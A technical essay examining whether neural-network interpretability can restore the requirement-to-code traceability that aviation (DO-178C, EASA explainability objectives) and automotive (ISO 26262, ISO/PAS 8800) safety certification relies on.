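# Whether interpretability can restore code-level traceability when neural networks are certified

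## What code traceability gives a certifier, and what a neural network takes away

In certification, a public authority decides whether a product meets the safety rules for its kind and may enter service. For aircraft, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Software is harder for them to assess than physical parts. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, and they can test a sample of bearings to estimate how fast the rest will wear out. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) observes that statistical quality assurance of this kind does not apply to software, and nobody can test every input to a program of any size. The authorities therefore want evidence of how developers built the software as well as how it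 behaves. Much of that evidence is traceability, which means documented links in both directions between requirements, design, implementation and tests.

A trained neural network breaks this chain because its behaviour depends on many numbers that were set by an algorithm rather than written by an engineer. Researchers have developed several ways to explain what a network does. Whether these explanations could replace the missing links depends on what a certifier uses those links for.

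### The chain in ordinary software

DO-178C is the governing document for airborne software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, and both the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show compliance. It sets objectives and leaves developers fairly free to choose how to meet them.

Engineers first assess the safety of the whole system, write system requirements, and allocate some of these to software. Software developers use the allocated requirements to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then divide the software into components (the architecture) and refine the high-level requirements into low-level ones, which DO-178C defines as "software requirements from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and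 a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. Testers write tests against both the high-level and low-level requirements.

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe the typical traceability link as a comment, added by hand above a function, that gives the number of a requirement. Some requirements have no parent because they come from a design choice. Developers must report these "derived" requirements to the people who assess system safety, who might otherwise never hear of them.

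For the most critical software, traceability extends beyond source code to the object code that the compiler generates. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which execute every source statement of a logic-heavy program may execute 75% or less of its object code. If the compiler emits instructions that cannot be traced to a source statement, the developer must verify them separately. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, 2015) describes a tool built to analyse the links between source and object code in an Airbus control system. The certification authorities accepted the workflow.

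A small invented case, adapted from an altitude check in the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, shows the chain at work. The high-level requirement is that the software shall tell the crew when the aircraft is above 2,500 feet. The low-level requirement, LLR-12.1, is to return true if the altitude exceeds 2500 and false otherwise. A programmer writes this:

```c
/* LLR-12.1 */
bool above_2500(int altitude, bool maintenance)
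{
    if (maintenance)
        return false;
    return altitude > 2500;
}
```

The test for LLR-12.1 runs the function at altitudes of 2499, 2500 and 2501 with the maintenance flag off. The function returns the expected results of false, false and true, so it passes. But a reviewer who tries to trace each line to LLR-12.1 finds no basis there for the check on `maintenance`, which may be left over from a bench trial. If the flag stuck on in flight, the crew would lose the indication. Tests written from the requirements would not reveal this fault, because no requirement mentions maintenance.

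### Coverage as the second net

Under DO-178C, developers supplement code review by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. In the example, the tests never reach `return false`, so a coverage tool would flag the line. Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible causes for code that the tests never run: a gap in the tests, a gap in the requirements, dead code, or deliberately deactivated code. The developer has to identify the cause and resolve it.

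Three coverage measures are in use, each stricter than the last. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, meaning every true-or-false expression, to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

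MC/DC, the strictest measure, can expose an unwanted condition in a line that the tests do run. Suppose the programmer had written the whole function as `return altitude > 2500 && !maintenance;`. The same three altitudes would run every statement and make the decision both true and false, so statement and decision coverage would be complete despite the stray condition. MC/DC coverage would still be incomplete, because no test varies `maintenance` by itself.

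MC/DC also requires far fewer tests than exhaustive testing, which is largely why it exists. A decision with *n* independent inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, but 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For a decision with 36 inputs, a size that occurs in real avionics code, that means at least 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

Code can have full coverage and still be wrong. Tests at altitudes of 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC for a comparison with 2500, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 10,000 by mistake. Developers may not reach full coverage by writing tests from the code, because the expected results of such tests tend to be whatever the code already does. A line counts as exercised only if a test has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to, so coverage depends on tracing. Requirements-based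 tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage shows that no code lies outside those tests. Together they give reasonable confidence that the software contains no unintended function.

### How much rigour, and for what

The depth of all this depends on the design assurance level, a grade that engineers assign from the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Low-level requirements | Structural coverage |
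|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Required | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Required | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Required | Statement |
| D | Minor | Not required | None |
| E | No safety effect | Not required | None |

From Level B upward, someone other than the developer must also carry out many of the checks.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) helps explain the gap between Levels C and D, which matters a good deal for neural networks. The paper reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. At Level D, the core of that argument has two premises: the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements, and the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. For Level C, Holloway and Graydon first added low-level requirements to the core, but later moved them, with the agreement of several DO-178C specialists, to a separate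 argument about whether the evidence justifies confidence. On this reading, the trace down to the code is a further reason to believe the test results. A developer who cannot supply it can still show that the software meets its requirements in testing, but can offer a certifier much less evidence about untested inputs.

For the certifier a trace does five jobs:

1. It shows that the developers implemented every requirement.
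2. It shows that a requirement, or a recorded design decision, justifies every part of the implementation.
3. It shows where a fault lies, by leading from a failed test to a requirement and from there to the code.
4. It shows what a change affects, including which tests to repeat.
5. It lets an independent reviewer check all of this without relying on the developer's word.

*SWE-052*, NASA's traceability rule for its own software, gives much the same reasons, along with several about teamwork and cost. It calls an element with no parent, such as the maintenance check, an "orphan". The team must discuss each orphan and, if it is necessary, write the missing requirement.

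### What a trace does not prove

Networks should not be held to a standard that ordinary software does not meet. A trace records only that somebody claimed a justification. In the example, the comment `LLR-12.1` stands above the entire function, including the stray check, and a reviewer in a hurry could approve it all. Aravantinos and Diehl treat traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, useful mainly because they make people think about why a piece of code is there. They add that filling in links on both sides is easy, but making sure that the links cover everything is harder.

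Software can also be fully traceable and still unsafe, because its requirements may be incomplete. DO-178C takes the safety requirements as given. Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that correct software is therefore safe only if those requirements already contain everything needed for safety.

Even so, Holloway reported soon after DO-178C appeared that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aviation accident to a software error. The standard as a whole deserves credit for that, but nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to traces. Holloway concedes that it is hard to work out why the standard succeeds because it doesn't state the reasons behind it.

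The comment in the example is useful because a competent person can read both the requirement and the code and see whether they match. A developer could also type `LLR-12.1` at the top of a file of network weights, but no reviewer could check that link.

### Where the chain breaks in a network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze the weights after training. The aircraft then runs inference code, which does the arithmetic using the frozen weights.

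Programmers write the inference code from a description of the layers, and a reviewer can trace it like any other code. But the same code would run a network that finds runways and one that finds birds. The two networks differ in their weights, which can number from millions to billions. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) worked on detecting other aircraft by camera. Their paper, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, describes the DO-178 principle as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, and concludes that this principle breaks down when the function is in the parameters.

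Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, rule out classifying a large neural network's weights as a parameter data item. DO-178C uses this category for configuration tables and databases that change how software behaves without changing its code. The developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. They consider this impossible for a large network that nobody can read, though it is practical for a small table.

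The deeper problem is one step up the chain, in the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that for most networks these cannot exist. If engineers could refine "recognise pedestrians" into statements precise enough to code from, they could split the problem into parts and program each part by hand. They use a network when decades of such attempts have done worse. The requirements are therefore missing because of the kind of function people give to networks, and making a network more readable would not by itself supply them. Even if an interpretability method revealed exactly what a group of neurons computes, there would still be no written requirement to compare it with.

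The argument does not cover every network. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has a function that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs too much computing power. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes it as a low-criticality trial. Engineers had already worked out the problem by hand, so a reviewer at least has an account of what the network should compute, even if no individual weight follows from it.

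Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the problem in a different way, by treating the trained network as the low-level requirement. The network consists of arithmetic operations that a programmer can turn into code without further information, so it literally meets the definition. But low-level requirements must also be accurate, consistent and traceable to the level above, and human reviewers cannot establish any of that for a network they do not understand. Those objectives do not apply at Level D, so the approach works there. From Level C upward, it only moves the gap in traceability from between the code and the low-level requirements to between the low-level requirements and the level above.

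A neural network undermines some of the five jobs more than others. Developers can still test it against its high-level requirements, but they cannot expect it to pass every test, so the first job survives only in a statistical form. The second mostly fails because no one can point to a requirement that justifies a given weight. If the network misses an aircraft at dusk, developers can still trace the failed test back to a requirement, but they can trace it forward only to the weights as a whole. Retraining to fix the fault may change every weight, and so could affect everything the network does. An independent reviewer can check the test records and the version of the weight file, but cannot read its contents.

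### Why the coverage figures stop meaning anything

Code coverage, the second safeguard for conventional software, is a weak check on a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage of a network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list the same weakness among the known obstacles to certification. Inference code has almost no branches, so each input runs nearly all of it. A coverage tool can't flag an unwanted behaviour, the network's equivalent of the maintenance check, because the behaviour has no line of its own and is spread over weights that every test uses.

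Counting each neuron as a separate decision does not help much. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that with a smooth activation function (the fixed function a neuron applies to its sum), no neuron contains an if-then-else, so a single test satisfies MC/DC. Many networks instead use the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron then has two branches, so the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every neuron added. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) calls full coverage intractable.

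Researchers have proposed substitutes, the best known of which is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates above some threshold. The testing system DeepXplore introduced it as a counterpart to statement coverage. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reported that a handful of training inputs could achieve 100% neuron coverage. It proposed stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC, in which tests must show that neurons in one layer independently affect neurons in the next. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents a tool that compares six coverage metrics.

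Stricter coverage criteria make tests more demanding and can reveal inputs on which a network fails, which is useful to a developer. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* objects that engineers cannot fix in advance what a neuron means and can only try to work it out afterwards, so covering neurons is unlikely to bring direct benefits. For a certifier, this objection seems decisive to me. The paper promotes a rival measure based on the input data, but the objection does not depend on that measure. Statement coverage has value because each statement traces to a requirement. If a neuron traces to nothing, activating it in tests does not show whether it should be there, however many tests are run.

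### Three words that people confuse

The obvious remedy is to find out what the parts of a network do, but three related terms need to be distinguished. In the standards, explainability is a capability that a system must have. Bezzecchi and colleagues give EASA's definition, which is roughly the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. The definition doesn't specify a method. One option is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output produced after training by a separate method. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the answer. Such explanations concern particular outputs and need not identify anything inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal parts of a network and the computation they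 carry out. It is the closest of the three to what a code reviewer does. A saliency map that satisfies a demand for explainability may do nothing for the second purpose of a trace.

The idea of linking parts of a neural network to meanings is older than most of the methods for doing it. In 2017, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* suggested replacing the link from specification to code with a link from individual neurons to the features that activate them. A year later, Aravantinos and Diehl judged it impossible, at least for the time being, to interpret a particular neuron's role, and proposed tracing the training data and the engineers' decisions instead.

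## What aviation guidance asks to be explained

EASA has taken an approach similar to the one Aravantinos and Diehl proposed. Its machine learning guidance focuses mainly on the training data and on the decisions engineers make as they turn that data into a model. The guidance also contains 19 explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19), most of which a developer can meet without examining the model's weights.

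These objectives come from Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024. The paper has no legal force, but it gives developers early notice of what EASA is likely to expect, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that act alongside a person who can override them (Level 2), provided that developers freeze the model before approval.

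EASA also limits how critical a network's function can be. For supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, EASA will at first accept networks only at DAL C or below. For unsupervised learning, where the examples carry no answers, the limit is DAL D. DO-178C requires low-level requirements from DAL C upward, which is awkward because most networks have none. EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute.

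### The process around the network

Learning assurance is the set of planned actions developers take to show that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs it never saw in training.

EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, in a joint project that ended in 2020. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and verification coming up the right. The joint project added a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the W-shaped process and apply it to a camera system that looks for other aircraft. For such a system the steps run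 roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, based on what the whole system must do.
2. They collect, label and process images for training, validation and testing, in line with those requirements.
3. Before training starts, they choose the performance measures, the candidate network designs and the method for picking a winner.
4. They train and validate repeatedly until they have the best-performing model.
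5. They evaluate that one model on the test images, study its failures and pass these to the people who assess safety.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They check the converted model for speed, memory use and any loss of accuracy.
8. They check independently that the team used the data correctly throughout, and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the requirements of the component and of the system around it.

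The order matters because, if engineers tried many models on the test images and kept the best, its score would overstate how well it performs on new images. Cima and colleagues therefore keep the test set out of the training and validation cycle, and warn that anyone who evaluates several models on it must carefully control how they do so.

A reviewer can trace a requirement through this process. If a requirement mentions dusk, the reviewer can ask for the dusk images, the training run that used them, the resulting version of the model and its test results at dusk. This is traceability in the ordinary sense, and it restores much of the independent reviewer's job. But the links don't extend inside the network, and the process never requires anyone to explain what a layer or a neuron is for.

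EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that the W-shaped process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, particularly for a neural network. This is the main opening that aviation guidance leaves for interpretability.

The same page of Issue 02 limits how an applicant can use that opening. Learning assurance is a prerequisite, and without the confidence it provides, explainability is "impractical". An applicant therefore can't use an explanation to make up for weak tests. This seems right, because if a detector misses half the aircraft in its test images, a good explanation of how it finds the other half is no reason to approve it.

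This is somewhat circular, since EASA also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance. The two positions are compatible if engineers use explanations to look for faults during development, and present them to a certifier only once the model has passed its tests. Cima and colleagues were even more tentative. One aim of their project was to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any".

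### Who needs an explanation, and for what

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability (objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09) is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want detail about how the model works. Operational explainability (EXP-10 to EXP-19) is for users of the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs an explanation at any point in the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant works out what each of them needs. EASA says the explanations should support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the trained model, and showing the absence of unintended behaviours.

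These goals overlap with the five jobs of a trace, but they don't match them one for one.

| Job of a trace | Nearest provision in Issue 02 | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Show that every requirement is implemented | Stronger input-output link | It can show what drove an answer, but tests must still show that the answer is right |
| Show that every part is justified | Absence of unintended behaviours | It concerns behaviours, and leaves the parts without a justification |
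| Show where a fault lies | Detection of residual bias | It points to a kind of input, seldom to a place in the network |
| Show what a change affects | No explainability goal | The developer repeats whole objectives after a change |
| Let an independent reviewer check | Certification authorities are among the audiences | No objective makes the explanation itself checkable |

Unintended behaviours matter most. In ordinary software, tracing and structural coverage together support the claim that there are none. EASA keeps this claim for neural networks but offers no measure of how much explanation is needed to support it. An explanation is useful if it reveals an unwanted behaviour, but finding nothing is weak evidence that none exist unless the applicant can also state how much of the network the explanation covered.

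Issue 02 has a table showing which objectives a developer must address again when reusing a learned component, for each of four kinds of change. The monitoring and recording objectives apply to all four, and the choice of explanation methods applies to three. The table shows which activities to repeat but, unlike a trace, does not show which tests need not be rerun.

### Explaining the network or explaining an answer

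EXP-03 is the only objective likely to lead someone to examine the model's weights. It requires the applicant to identify and document the methods that meet the needs listed under EXP-02. EASA allows item-level explanations, which concern the model as a whole, and output-level explanations, which concern a particular answer after the model has given it. The applicant may use either or both.

EASA points to the CoDANN II report for examples of methods, all of which suit convolutional networks. These networks are a common design for processing images. They slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and the filters respond to local patterns.

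Three work at item level:

- **Filter visualisation** displays the filters as images. In the first layer a person may recognise an edge or a patch of colour. Filters in later layers take other filters' outputs as their input, so they are much harder to read.
- **Generative methods** construct an artificial image that excites a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible.
- **Maximally activating inputs** are the real images, out of some collection, that excite that part most.

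Three more work at output level:

- **Local approximation** fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the network's behaviour close to one input. The simple model's weights then show which aspects of that input mattered.
- **Activation visualisation** displays how strongly the parts of the network responded to one input.
- **Saliency maps** also belong here, since each one concerns a single image.

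Item-level methods come closer to what a code reviewer does, but don't match it. Suppose the images that most strongly activate one neuron in the aircraft detector all show a small dark shape against bright sky. An engineer might reasonably label it a distant-aircraft neuron. But those images don't show what activates the neuron more weakly, or what later layers do with its output. And if they all also contained a horizon, the engineer would have to find out whether the neuron responds to the shape or the horizon.

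EASA treats this list as illustrative. It expects research to produce better techniques and, with them, further objectives or means of compliance. The applicant chooses the method, so an applicant could use mechanistic interpretability under EXP-03 without any change to the text. An applicant could also document a saliency map without analysing the network's internals. Issue 02 sets no minimum depth or accuracy for the explanation.

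### Confidence, monitoring and records

The next four objectives resemble requirements for warning systems. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate the confidence level of its output, based on actual measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires it to monitor whether its inputs lie inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions within which the learned component must perform. EXP-06 requires similar monitoring of outputs, which must stay within specified performance boundaries, and EXP-07 requires it for the confidence level.

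EXP-05 is harder to meet than it looks because it covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. An image can pass every range check and still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, low sun, haze and a snow-covered ridge might each be common in training but never occur together.

The guidance includes a confidence figure under explainability. A value of 0.6 doesn't show how the network reached its answer, but it can help a monitor keep the network's use within conditions like those tested, which are the conditions that test results support claims about. Monitors can also raise an alarm on many of the strangest untested inputs, so a developer who has them depends less on the assurance that a trace gives about such inputs.

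However, monitors offer little protection against unintended behaviour that occurs in ordinary conditions. The stray maintenance check in the altitude function would have silenced the crew's warning at normal altitudes, so a monitor on the altitude range would not have detected the fault.

EXP-08 adds the results of this monitoring to the data that the system must record, and EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve whatever is needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends these records for operators watching for unsafe use, developers checking whether real inputs have drifted from what they originally assumed, and accident investigators reconstructing events. The records should give the sequence of inputs and outputs and show when communication between system and user broke down. On an aircraft, the memory for accident records must survive a crash.

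EASA does not ask for a record of what happened inside the network. This may matter less if the model is frozen. If the recorder keeps the inputs exactly as the network received them, an investigator can run them through the same model again to recover the internal activations, then apply whatever explanation methods exist by that time. For a camera system, keeping exact inputs means storing a great deal of video, and compressing it could alter the details that caused the error. Anyone who hopes to use interpretability in an investigation should settle the recording format early.

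### What the crew needs

The need for operational explainability depends on how much the system changes the user's work. A Level 1A system only helps a person perceive things, for instance by highlighting nearby aircraft on a display, and EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient. The need starts at Level 1B, where a system helps the user choose, for instance by suggesting a route or, like the Collins Aerospace function, a cruise altitude. Level 3B, the most automated level, has no end user to receive an explanation.

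Under EXP-10, the applicant should characterise the need for explanation for each output. The explanation must then be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant, meaning that the user can judge from it whether a decision is appropriate (EXP-12). EXP-13 covers the amount of detail, EXP-14 the user's ability to adjust it, and EXP-15 the timing. Under EXP-16, the user can ask for more.

EASA's reasoning is mostly about the crew's attention. A long explanation in an emergency takes time the crew don't have, while a terse one may leave them unable to judge the advice. A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, there may be no benefit in explaining anything until later. EASA also counts what pilots learn about the system in training as "latent" explainability, since they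 can use it to interpret the system's behaviour themselves.

None of this would help a reviewer trace a requirement, and EASA does not claim that it would, but the two purposes are easy to confuse. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a decision aid by Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition that EASA ran at its September 2026 conference. The company says its software is meant to make its reasoning traceable to the flight crew. Being able to follow a comparison of diversion airports is valuable to a pilot, but "traceable" here is unrelated to links between requirements and implementation.

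EXP-17 is a single sentence requiring the applicant to ensure that each explanation given to the user is valid. Of the 19 objectives, it comes closest to requiring faithfulness, meaning that an explanation matches what the model actually computes. EASA suggests means of compliance for most of the neighbouring objectives but not for this one. This gap matters in practice because an explanation can be clear and timely but still wrong, and some popular saliency maps fail simple tests of whether they depend on the model at all. EXP-03 has no equivalent requirement for the explanations that engineers and certifiers use.

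The last two objectives also concern monitoring. Users need procedures for responding when a monitor reports low confidence or conditions outside the ODD (EXP-18), and they need to learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

| Objectives | What the applicant provides | Does anyone have to look inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | A list of audiences and their needs | No |
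| EXP-03 | Documented explanation methods | Only if the chosen method requires it |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | A confidence indication and monitors | No |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Records of operation | No |
| EXP-10 to EXP-17 | Explanations suited to the user | Possibly, to show that they are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Procedures and warnings | No |

### From concept paper to rule

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis. EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

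The NPA sets out a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics across aviation. It applies to systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the framework classifies systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as a further criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements. Explainability remains part of the framework, and the scope of explainability may grow slightly. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides Waller presented for the agency, shows the part of the ethics assessment about people's interaction with AI moving into the explainability objectives.

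A second NPA will connect the general framework to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when Ryan reported that comments on the first NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Until both steps are complete, an applicant who cites an objective by number, such as EXP-03, should also cite which issue of the Concept Paper it comes from, because EASA is still revising that guidance.

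EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge; and to Level 3 systems that can operate with the human user remote or absent. EASA still called it a proposed issue in September.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, summarises the opening chapters. According to the post, the proposal keeps the division between operational and development explainability. It also describes the ODD, along with the broader operating conditions of the whole system, as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who can't show which rule produced an output instead shows that the output arose within the declared conditions.

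If the summary is accurate, EASA has named what the monitoring objectives already covered. The ODD can serve part of the purpose of code-level traceability, since it ties data, tests and operation to one written description that a reviewer can check. But it describes only the conditions under which the network runs, not what the network does in them. It cannot justify any part of the implementation and, like the monitors, cannot reveal unwanted behaviour in normal use.

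Issue 02 rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component. The post also reports a proposal to allow a reduction of one level, within limits, for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. If those limits allow a function to move from DAL C to DAL D, DO-178C would no longer require the developer to write low-level requirements for it. Proving a safety benefit might then help a developer gain certification more than explaining the network would.

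EASA's recent advice to other regulators is consistent with this. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) admits that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. It suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions on AI assurance cover data selection and model verification. Explanations come up only in the questions on the human role, alongside alerts and training.

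### The industry standard and the American approach

EASA also expects to draw on an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint group of EUROCAE and SAE, the American engineering society, was still writing when Issue 02 came out in March 2024. Its scope is narrower than EASA's, covering only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, up to DAL C. It acknowledges more plainly than EASA does that low-level design made by a machine is not directly traceable.

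That position has an advantage over treating the trained network as the low-level requirement, as Dmitriev and colleagues do at Level D. It makes the break in traceability explicit, so an applicant has to offer other evidence instead of trace links that no reviewer could check. The drawback is that all of this evidence then has to come from the data, the training process and the tests. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the same shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

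The FAA prefers to measure properties of the deployed model, and gives less weight to how the model was developed or whether anyone can explain it. A measurement gives the applicant and the authority the same number to argue about, which an explanation rarely does. But like any test, it covers only the inputs someone chose to measure.

The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. EASA also requires measured performance before it considers an explanation, and its objectives on confidence and monitoring apply to the system in operation. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty of harmonising the two authorities' regulations to their very different rulemaking processes. A developer seeking approval from both authorities would do well to start with the measurements, which both will want, and to treat explanation as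 supporting evidence for the European application.

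## What automotive standards ask to be explained

Carmakers have no counterpart to EASA's list of explainability objectives. They mainly use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and developers use them to argue that a product is safe enough to sell.

Three automotive standards apply to a learned component. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for a situation it meets, such as low sun shining into a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) sum up the differences as questions in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. The question for ISO 26262 is whether developers have implemented the specified function correctly, for ISO 21448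 whether that function is safe enough, and for ISO/PAS 8800 whether people can trust the AI system's decisions. Code-level traceability mainly helps answer the ISO 26262 question.

### Traceability in conventional vehicle software

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 first assign each hazard of a vehicle function an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard. The goal and the requirements that follow from it take on the hazard's ASIL.

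ISO 26262 requires each safety requirement to be traceable up to its source, down to the detailed requirements or design that fulfil it, and to the tests that check it. The chain begins with a hazard, a step earlier than in DO-178C.

Software units, the smallest pieces that developers can test separately, are at the bottom of the chain. Developers design each unit, code it and verify it with methods that the standard grades by ASIL. The table shows the grades for inspection (a formal review of the unit by people) and for three kinds of structural coverage. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every branch in the code and is close to aviation's decision coverage.

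| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

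A developer may leave out a highly recommended method but has to justify why the others are enough.

### Which methods still worked on a network

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) checked how much of the standard's first edition, from 2011, applied to machine learning. That edition's software part lists 75 techniques, 34 for units and the rest for the architecture. Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers would still program the architecture and use machine learning only inside units.

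Some of the 34 unit techniques, such as testing at boundary values, work unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break a network's links or change its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through a unit step by step. About 40% do not apply because they concern code itself, like the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are mostly ones for lower ASILs, so they help least with the highest-risk functions.

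The 40% figure gives a naming rule the same weight as a thorough test, so it doesn't measure lost safety. Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO state the intent behind each technique. For example, the naming rule exists to make code clearer, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that increases clarity. An interpretability method might then qualify if someone had shown that it helps reviewers understand a network. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in the standard's software part and proposed new ones to fill the gaps.

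Their point about units has held up better than the count. End-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands, have no separately developed units. Researchers might still find parts with distinct functions inside such a network, but Salay and colleagues object that these parts emerge during training and that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. The developer would therefore have to recheck any map of the network's parts after every retraining. In ordinary software, most trace links survive a change made elsewhere in the program.

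### The chain in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO charges for the full text, but the scope, introduction and contents list are free. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of its requirements. He sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO group responsible for the specification.

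The specification's introduction says that AI has too many uses in vehicles for ISO to set detailed requirements on the process or the product. ISO instead gives principles for building each project's assurance argument, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. The specification covers the AI system and its trained models. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says that a conventional component inside that system, such as one that prepares the input data, stays under ISO 26262.

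Developers derive the safety requirements for an AI system from several sources. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists functional requirements, safety requirements that engineers have allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. As Hawkins restates the rules, the developer must then do the following:

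- trace each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or else to a possible cause of inadequate performance;
- allocate the requirements to AI components;
- ensure traceability between these requirements and the requirements on the datasets;
- write test cases, with pass/fail criteria, that adequately verify each component's requirements.

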